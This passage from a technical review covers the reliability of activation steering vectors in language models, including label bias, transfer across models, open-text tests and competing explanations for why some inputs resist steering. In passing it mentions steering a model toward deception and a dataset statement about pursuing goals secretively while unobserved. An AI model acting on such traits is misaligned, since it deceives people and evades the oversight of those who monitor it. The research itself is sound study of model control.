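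In the real tests, steering worked better towards B in the dataset on neutral goals and towards A in one on self-awareness. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

Conversely, a vector can look perfectly reliable because it follows the labels. The unbalanced vectors that Gao and colleagues built moved every test pair towards the target answer as long as the letters kept their meanings, so testing only that format would have revealed no anti-steerable inputs. When the letters were reassigned, 94 to 98% of pairs still moved towards the old letter.

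Gao and colleagues then tried a stronger form of balancing, in which they built a vector under each of the six possible letter assignments, averaged the six, and rescaled the result to the original length. Meaning now had more influence than the labels in three of the four models, while in Mistral the labels still had slightly more. With the original letters, the effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so most of the apparent success had probably come from the letters. When the answers were words such as "taboo" and "expected", the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Balancing therefore seems well worth doing, even though it didn't remove steerability bias from the datasets that Tan and colleagues used.

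### How well one model or prompt predicts another

Tan and colleagues also asked whether the same datasets are easy to steer in different models and with different prompts. To change the prompts, they added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either in the system message or before the question. They compared the results with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two lists put the datasets in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

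| Steerability compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen, original prompts | 0.769 |
| Llama and Qwen, changed prompts | 0.586 |
| Original and changed prompts, Llama | 0.891 |
| Original and changed prompts, Qwen | 0.694 |

They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. "Mostly" is fair for the original prompts, where one model's ranking accounts for 59% of the variation in the other's, but not for the changed prompts, where it accounts for 34%. These shares are the squares of the rank correlations between the models.

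Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the slopes. If every slope in Qwen were a tenth of the slope in Llama, the correlation would still be 1. Steering was weaker on average with changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, though the order of the datasets was fairly stable. The correlations also don't show whether the same questions are anti-steerable in both models. The spread of slopes within a dataset was less consistent between the models, with a correlation of 0.465 for the original prompts.

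If a vector fails on the same dataset in two models, the wording of the questions may be to blame rather than the concept, because both models answered the same questions, including any badly written ones. For example, the dataset on whether a model believes that humans are watching it includes the statement "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". Agreeing with that is a strange way to express a belief about being watched. Steering might work well on a better dataset for the same belief.

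Vectors transferred somewhat better when the added sentence had changed the unsteered model's answers less. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the change in propensity and the share of steerability retained. It is still a practical problem, since people often want to steer a model where it would otherwise behave differently.

### Other steering methods across 36 models

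Two models are a small sample, but Tan and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B in an appendix and again found high correlations between every pair of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They examined three methods, none of which uses contrast pairs. The first is the function vector, which Jorgensen and colleagues had used to test mean-centring. Here it is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads. The second, the task vector, replaces the activation at one layer with one recorded after worked examples. The third, DoLa, compares the next-token probabilities implied by the last layer with those implied by an earlier one, without adding anything to the activations.

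For function and task vectors, there were eleven simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating. The aim was to match the accuracy that the model reaches with five worked examples in its prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task came close:

| Method | At least half of that accuracy | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
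| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures are best cases, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the best result from a long search over layers and, for the function vectors in the second row, also over strengths and numbers of heads. Even so, nearly a quarter of the combinations never reached half the accuracy that five examples gave. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. DoLa raised one measure of accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the family its inventors had tested it on. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered the score from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

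These results don't measure how reliable CAA is, although later papers often cite them as evidence about steering in general. They are also consistent with the claim that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because that claim is about how datasets rank within each model, and two models can rank them the same way while one responds far more strongly overall. For CAA, the results are a reason to be cautious about generalising from a handful of models, since all three of these methods had looked good on the few models in their original papers.

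### CAA on newer models

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* still listed replication on a wider range of models as future work in February 2026. Two later studies have done part of this work.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, applied the same slope measure to 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety, using six models that included Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Steerability still differed between datasets, so the variation isn't peculiar to Llama 2. It was higher where the positive and negative activations were further apart relative to their scatter, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) likewise found, in five models, that a measurement of the activations predicted which concepts would respond to steering.

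In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the seven behaviours from the original CAA work on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj used one set of questions to choose a layer and a coefficient, while limiting how much general ability the model could lose, and then tested the same settings on new questions. The best layers were about two-thirds of the way through Qwen and near the middle of the other three models.

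The average effects were nearly the same on new questions. Across 109 settings, the mean gain in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the first set of questions and 0.124 on the new set, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two. Random vectors of the same length had almost no average effect. When the loss of ability was limited to three percentage points, 48 of the 55 settings that used any steering gave a gain clearly above zero.

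This is good evidence that an average effect will recur on similar questions, but it doesn't show how many questions moved the wrong way. If two-thirds of the questions gained 0.37 and the rest lost 0.37, the average would be 0.123, and it would be just as likely to recur on a new sample. Neither Raj nor Bhattarai and Alhanai report how many inputs were anti-steerable.

The closest thing to one is in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026). Its method adjusts the coefficient to each prompt, and it improved the paper's score on just over 77% of prompts in tests that included Llama 3 models. But that score compares the steered output with the original output rather than one answer with another, so the remaining prompts are not necessarily anti-steerable in the sense used here.

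Steering worked less well on questions that were less similar to the ones used to build the vector. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. Steering moved the average in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but only nine of those effects were clearly different from zero. When a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, its effect on the other subject was typically a little under half as large.

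### From answer letters to free text

Nearly all of these numbers come from tests in which the model chooses between two answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledged that free text matters more, but defended their choice because earlier work had found a correlation between the two formats, and because a model that starts its response with a letter usually continues in line with it. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a model answering an open question never has to pick a letter.

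Raj tested the defence directly by applying the fixed settings to 24 open prompts per behaviour in all four models. A language model rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Refusal fell when Raj steered away from it but didn't rise when he steered towards it, and hallucination rose slightly either way. These averages leave out 12 of the 288 sets of responses, all from Llama 3.1, in which the model never stopped writing in at least one condition.

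The choice of model seems to matter more in free text too. Gao and colleagues found that the published hallucination vector had similar effects on two-option questions in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. On open prompts, it raised the rating by 2.72 points out of 10 in the 13B model but by only 0.29 in the 7B model, which could be noise. The sycophancy vector had more effect in the 7B model, where it raised the rating by 1.74 points, compared with an uncertain 0.49 in the 13B model. Three behaviours in two related models can't settle much, but they give little reason to assume that the dataset rankings from multiple-choice tests would hold in free text.

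#### Fifty behaviours in open text

The broadest test on open text is by Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including the vegan persona whose vectors improved with more examples. They built mean-difference vectors from 200 examples per behaviour and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait itself, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The table compares the average trait scores with those of a Llama model that had simply received an instruction to play the part:

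| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

How well steering worked could also differ between behaviours of the same type. Among the formatting habits, for example, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

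The high score for personality traits needs careful reading because it compares steering with prompting, not with the unsteered model, and a chat model may be agreeable and conscientious before anyone steers it. In Bas and Novak's account of the coefficient search, however, archetypes and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. They don't reconcile the two rankings, but public figures came last in both, so that result is the safest. All these results come from one model and one layer, and Bas and Novak suggest that some of the weaker behaviours might do better at another layer.

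As the coefficient increased, expression of the trait usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then fell. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start. A steerability score based on a straight line fitted between −1.5 and 1.5 can't show where the trait's expression would start to fall, or how readable the text would be by then.

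Steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance across all trials, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. If those trials cover the whole range of coefficients, as the description suggests, the averages include many settings that nobody would choose in practice. Using the best coefficient for each behaviour would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap, but not close it, because coherence and relevance were already falling at the strengths where the traits were most visible.

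## Why some concepts and inputs resist steering

The most common explanation for failed steering starts from the formula h′ = h + αv:

1. A steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction.
2. It can therefore work only if adding the concept means roughly the same change for every input.
3. In some datasets, the differences between positive and negative activations point in many directions.
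4. So no single vector captures the concept there, and steering fails.

Braun and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, develops it.

A little calculus shows what step 2 requires. For a weak push, the propensity on question i changes by about

Δmᵢ ≈ α gᵢ·v

where the gradient gᵢ lists how strongly the propensity responds to each entry of the activation. Steering works on that question if gᵢ·v is positive, which only requires an angle below 90 degrees. Step 2 is therefore too strict. If one question responds only to the first entry and another only to the second, the vector (1, 1) works for both.

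Step 3 has a bigger gap. It concerns how activations differ while the model reads the examples, but steering depends on how the output responds to shifting the activations. The argument works only if those differences predict that response well.

### Directional agreement and separability

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference dᵢ and the steering vector:

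agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Here are two invented datasets with two pairs each:

| Dataset | Differences | Mean difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0.97 |
| Scattered | (1, 4) and (1, −4) | (1, 0) | 0.24 |

All four differences have the same length. In the scattered dataset the large entries cancel, so the steering vector is only a quarter as long.

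Separability measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the line through their two averages. It is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread within a class:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

If the averages are 10 and 18 and both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 4. When both classes follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies 98% of examples correctly. If the standard deviations are 8 instead, d′ is 1 and the same cut-off classifies 69% correctly.

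The two measures can disagree because d′ does not depend on which examples are paired. Suppose three pairs of activations have the values 0 and 8, 20 and 28, and 40 and 48 along the line, and are otherwise identical. The differences agree perfectly, but d′ is only about 0.5 because the values vary so much between questions. Adding 8 would still move every negative activation exactly to its positive partner.

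### Braun's 36 datasets

Braun's thesis tests both measures on the plain prefilled CAA vectors described earlier, one for each of 36 datasets. Agreement and d′ each correlated significantly with the dataset's steerability rank, the average effect and the share of anti-steerable questions, meaning those that moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 9.5 to 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets and was about half in the six least steerable.

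Braun then asks whether inconsistent direction or inconsistent magnitude is to blame. Inconsistent magnitude could make a single coefficient fail, because some inputs would need a longer push than others. But it doesn't seem to explain why some datasets are harder to steer. The lengths of the differences had a single-peaked, roughly bell-shaped distribution in every dataset, and their spread relative to the dataset's average length was about the same in easy and hard datasets.

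The datasets did differ in the ratio, mentioned earlier, between the length of a typical difference and that of the steering vector. It was about 2 in the easiest datasets and more than 4 in the hardest. If all differences in a dataset were equally long, agreement would be one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest. So even in the easiest datasets, a typical difference is some 60 degrees away from the vector. Braun concludes that inconsistent direction is the main cause of unreliable steering.

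This is good evidence that varying lengths of activation differences don't explain why some datasets are harder to steer than others. It is weaker evidence about individual questions, because the length of an activation difference doesn't measure how large a push is needed to change the answer. A small push is enough when the model is almost undecided.

Vector length also explains part of the correlation with effect size. Braun added the vectors at their raw length, and scattered differences produce a shorter vector, so the same coefficient changes the activations less. The correlation with anti-steerable questions is more informative, since shortening a vector doesn't normally reverse its effect.

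Braun also measured separability along the directions of two trained classifiers, the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression. Both separated the classes with little or no overlap even in hard datasets, but this means little because 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each can almost always be separated perfectly, even with random labels. Separability along the Fisher direction wasn't significantly correlated with separability along the mean-difference line. The results therefore don't fully support the thesis's claim that separability predicts steering regardless of which line is used.

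The link between agreement and steering holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 between agreement and steerability in their six models. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviours between steering success and the separation of positive and negative examples. This doesn't refute Braun's result, because they didn't measure d′, which divides the separation by the spread within each class. They also describe the separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores.

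### Is the concept, the dataset or the read position at fault?

The scattered dataset in the table could come from a concept that has the same direction in every example. Suppose the concept always contributes (1, 0), while the answer letter contributes (0, 4) when the positive answer is A and (0, −4) when it is B. The differences are then (1, 4) and (1, −4). Agreement is only 0.24, but the mean difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept's contribution. Braun's examples end in an answer token of this kind, so agreement may largely measure the size of the concept's contribution relative to the token's.

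Braun and colleagues accept that steering may fail because of the examples rather than the concept. The thesis presents the concept as the more likely cause, because datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the other six. But all seven prompt types used the same questions, so a badly written dataset would produce the same pattern as a difficult concept. Testing each concept with two independently written datasets would help to distinguish these causes.

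Comparing the prompt types also comes close to a causal test of whether agreement improves steering. Adding an instruction to the examples made the differences within pairs agree much more with each other, but the resulting vectors steered no better. So higher agreement is not enough to improve steering, probably because some of it comes from the instruction that every pair repeats.

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest instead that when agreement is low, the concept does have a direction but the estimate of it is contaminated. They simulated activations with a known concept direction and found that agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. However, the simulation assumes that every concept has one direction, so it can't show whether real concepts do.

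Within a single dataset, steering also tends to work better at the layers where the differences agree more. When Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, agreement still had a correlation of 0.65 with steerability.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a long search to find. For each concept, they combined five pairs of prompts with 100 questions to get 500 activation differences. Agreement among these differences was quite different when activations were read at the last prompt token than when they were averaged over the response. At the last prompt token, agreement peaked at different layers for different concepts, and steering tended to work well at those layers. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score by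 39.8% on average.

Tests at one fixed layer, like Braun's, can therefore fail because the layer is wrong, even when a steering direction exists. Layer choice probably doesn't fully explain the poor results on Braun's datasets, because Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search on the ones that responded worst and nearly always found the same best layer.

Some concepts stayed difficult to steer even after Robertson and colleagues had tuned the layer and coefficient for each one. For these concepts, different prompts gave similar directions for any one question, but the direction changed from one question to the next. The more it changed, the lower the best score they found, with a correlation of −0.46. This result is the best support for the original argument because it doesn't depend on a shared layer or coefficient. But it is still a correlation, and differences in how much the direction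 changed account for only about a fifth of the variation in those scores.

If steering fails because inputs lack a common direction, a direction computed separately for each input should work better. Zou and colleagues' contrast vector is computed this way, and it beat their fixed vector on TruthfulQA. But their contrast method also puts opposing prompts around every input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the direction.

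### Present in a layer but not steerable from it

Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* bases its predictor on the model's output instead. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output weights directly to a middle layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers. A concept's linear accessibility at that layer, which can be measured without training anything, is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token.

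Billa wrote 25 families of prompts, each with two one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". The families had similar numbers of prompts and consistent templates. For the 23 or 24 that could be tested in each model, Billa compared the highest accessibility at any layer with the largest rise in the target word's probability under mean-difference steering:

| Model | Rank correlation, all families | Families with accessibility above 0.1 |
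|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The last column matters because many families had almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect, which raises the overall correlation. That column includes only 9 to 14 families per model. Across families that varied more in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

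Accessibility was high mostly on prompts that the model answered correctly anyway, so some of the correlation may reflect whether the prompts ever elicit the target words rather than how the model represents the concept.

The predictor helps explain why a layer can contain a concept and still be useless for steering. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a small neural network recovered the next word 91% of the time from layer 5 of 26, but the logit lens recovered nothing before layer 18. Billa found that steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

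For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and the output weights for the target word respond only to the second. At some layer, the positive and negative examples differ by (5, 0). A probe can detect the concept perfectly there, but adding (5, 0) doesn't raise the word's score. By a later layer, the model has copied the information into the second entry, so the difference is (5, 3), and adding that vector does raise the score.

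This explanation leaves out the layers between the one where the vector is added and the output. Those layers could convert a vector added early just as they convert the model's own information. That must happen in some cases, because CAA worked best before the middle of Llama 2 and ActAdd worked at layer 6 of 48. Billa found zero accessibility for the first 70 to 80% of the layers, so on a strict reading neither should have worked. Billa uses separability instead of the logit lens to explain why refusal can be steered from the middle layer of a small Llama model. The predictor is best supported for single-word answers to simple prompts.

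Accessibility doesn't guarantee success either. The distinction between even and odd numbers was moderately accessible in Gemma, at 0.27, but steering barely changed the answer. When Billa applied the output weights to the steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd".

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found the same gap between detection and control in medical errors. A probe's confidence on a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case (−0.002). About 88% of the signal that distinguished the errors was shared with computation that the task needs, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. So steering can also fail because the vector disturbs computation that the model needs for the task.

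Galeone and Ettorre (2026) warn in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that causes it isn't a reliable measure of steerability, because many different directions can detect the same behaviour. They found a single direction that both detected and caused the choice between plain JSON and Markdown formatting, but in another test the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.06.

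### Each input's own geometry

Neither account does much to explain why the same vector, at the same layer, helps with one question and backfires on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues look for the reason in each input. Their cylindrical representation hypothesis keeps the idea that every concept has a fixed direction, but drops the assumption that unrelated concepts lie at right angles. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

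Under the hypothesis, each input has its own axis, which runs from its current activation to one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the concept. A shared steering vector never matches this axis exactly:

v = part along the axis + sideways part + remainder

The part along the axis brings out the concept steadily. The sideways part can reinforce the target concept or competing ones, depending on its direction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues call the directions that reinforce the target "sensitive sectors", which differ between inputs. The axis and the ring of sideways directions around it give the cylinder its name.

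They also prove that an input's sensitive sectors can't be determined from its difference vector, which runs from its current activation to the desired one, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. Take three concepts in two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (3, 4) could be three units of A plus four of B, or five units of C. If C is the target concept, it's impossible to tell from (3, 4) alone whether C contributed to the difference.

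They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the vector, the concept appeared only at higher coefficients, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Both results fit the hypothesis. They also found that inputs with similar difference vectors didn't tend to need similar coefficients before the concept appeared (the correlation was −0.034).

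That null result is what the hypothesis predicts, but noisy difference vectors would produce it too. The proof shows only that the difference vector and the steering vector aren't enough to predict the outcome, and it leaves open whether something else about the input could. Gao, Zhang and colleagues present the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly.

The model's gradients may provide some of the missing information. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines how sensitive the model's behaviour is to small changes in the steering vector. Along the most sensitive directions, the effect on the logits depends on the Jacobian of the later layers, which varies erratically between inputs. In the formula at the start of this section, gᵢ would then change from question to question, so a small component of v along those directions could help one answer and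 harm another. In three of four tasks, keeping only the component of a CAA vector along the least sensitive directions revealed when the vector had the wrong sign. Gradients may therefore help predict some failures, at least for a whole task.

### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts are partly compatible. Gao, Zhang and colleagues interpret high directional agreement as a sign that the steering vector lies close to many inputs' axes, which would explain why agreement predicts average success. Still, taken on their own, the accounts make different predictions in some cases:

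| Case | No consistent direction | Not readable in the output | Each input's own geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences agree, but the logit lens can't read the concept | Steering works | Steering fails | Works for some inputs |
| Differences scatter, but the logit lens can read the concept | Steering fails | Steering works | Works for some inputs |
| Two inputs have nearly the same difference | Similar effects | Similar effects | Effects can differ |

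The correlation of −0.034 favours the last column in the third case. The first two cases remain open because none of these studies measured agreement, accessibility and the effect on each input on the same data.

The accounts have also been tested on different numbers of recipes. The evidence for directional agreement comes mostly from CAA, which was tested with seven prompt types in one model and with the standard recipe in six others. Robertson and colleagues add a search over layers and coefficients. Billa tested only mean differences. The cylindrical hypothesis was tested most widely, with several write positions and four construction methods, although two of these give the same vector. Most of its results come from two older models, and a larger one was used as a further check.

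A question that is hard to steer with one vector for a concept may still respond to another. In Braun's thesis, which compared vectors from seven prompt types, the questions that were hard to steer often differed from one vector to another.
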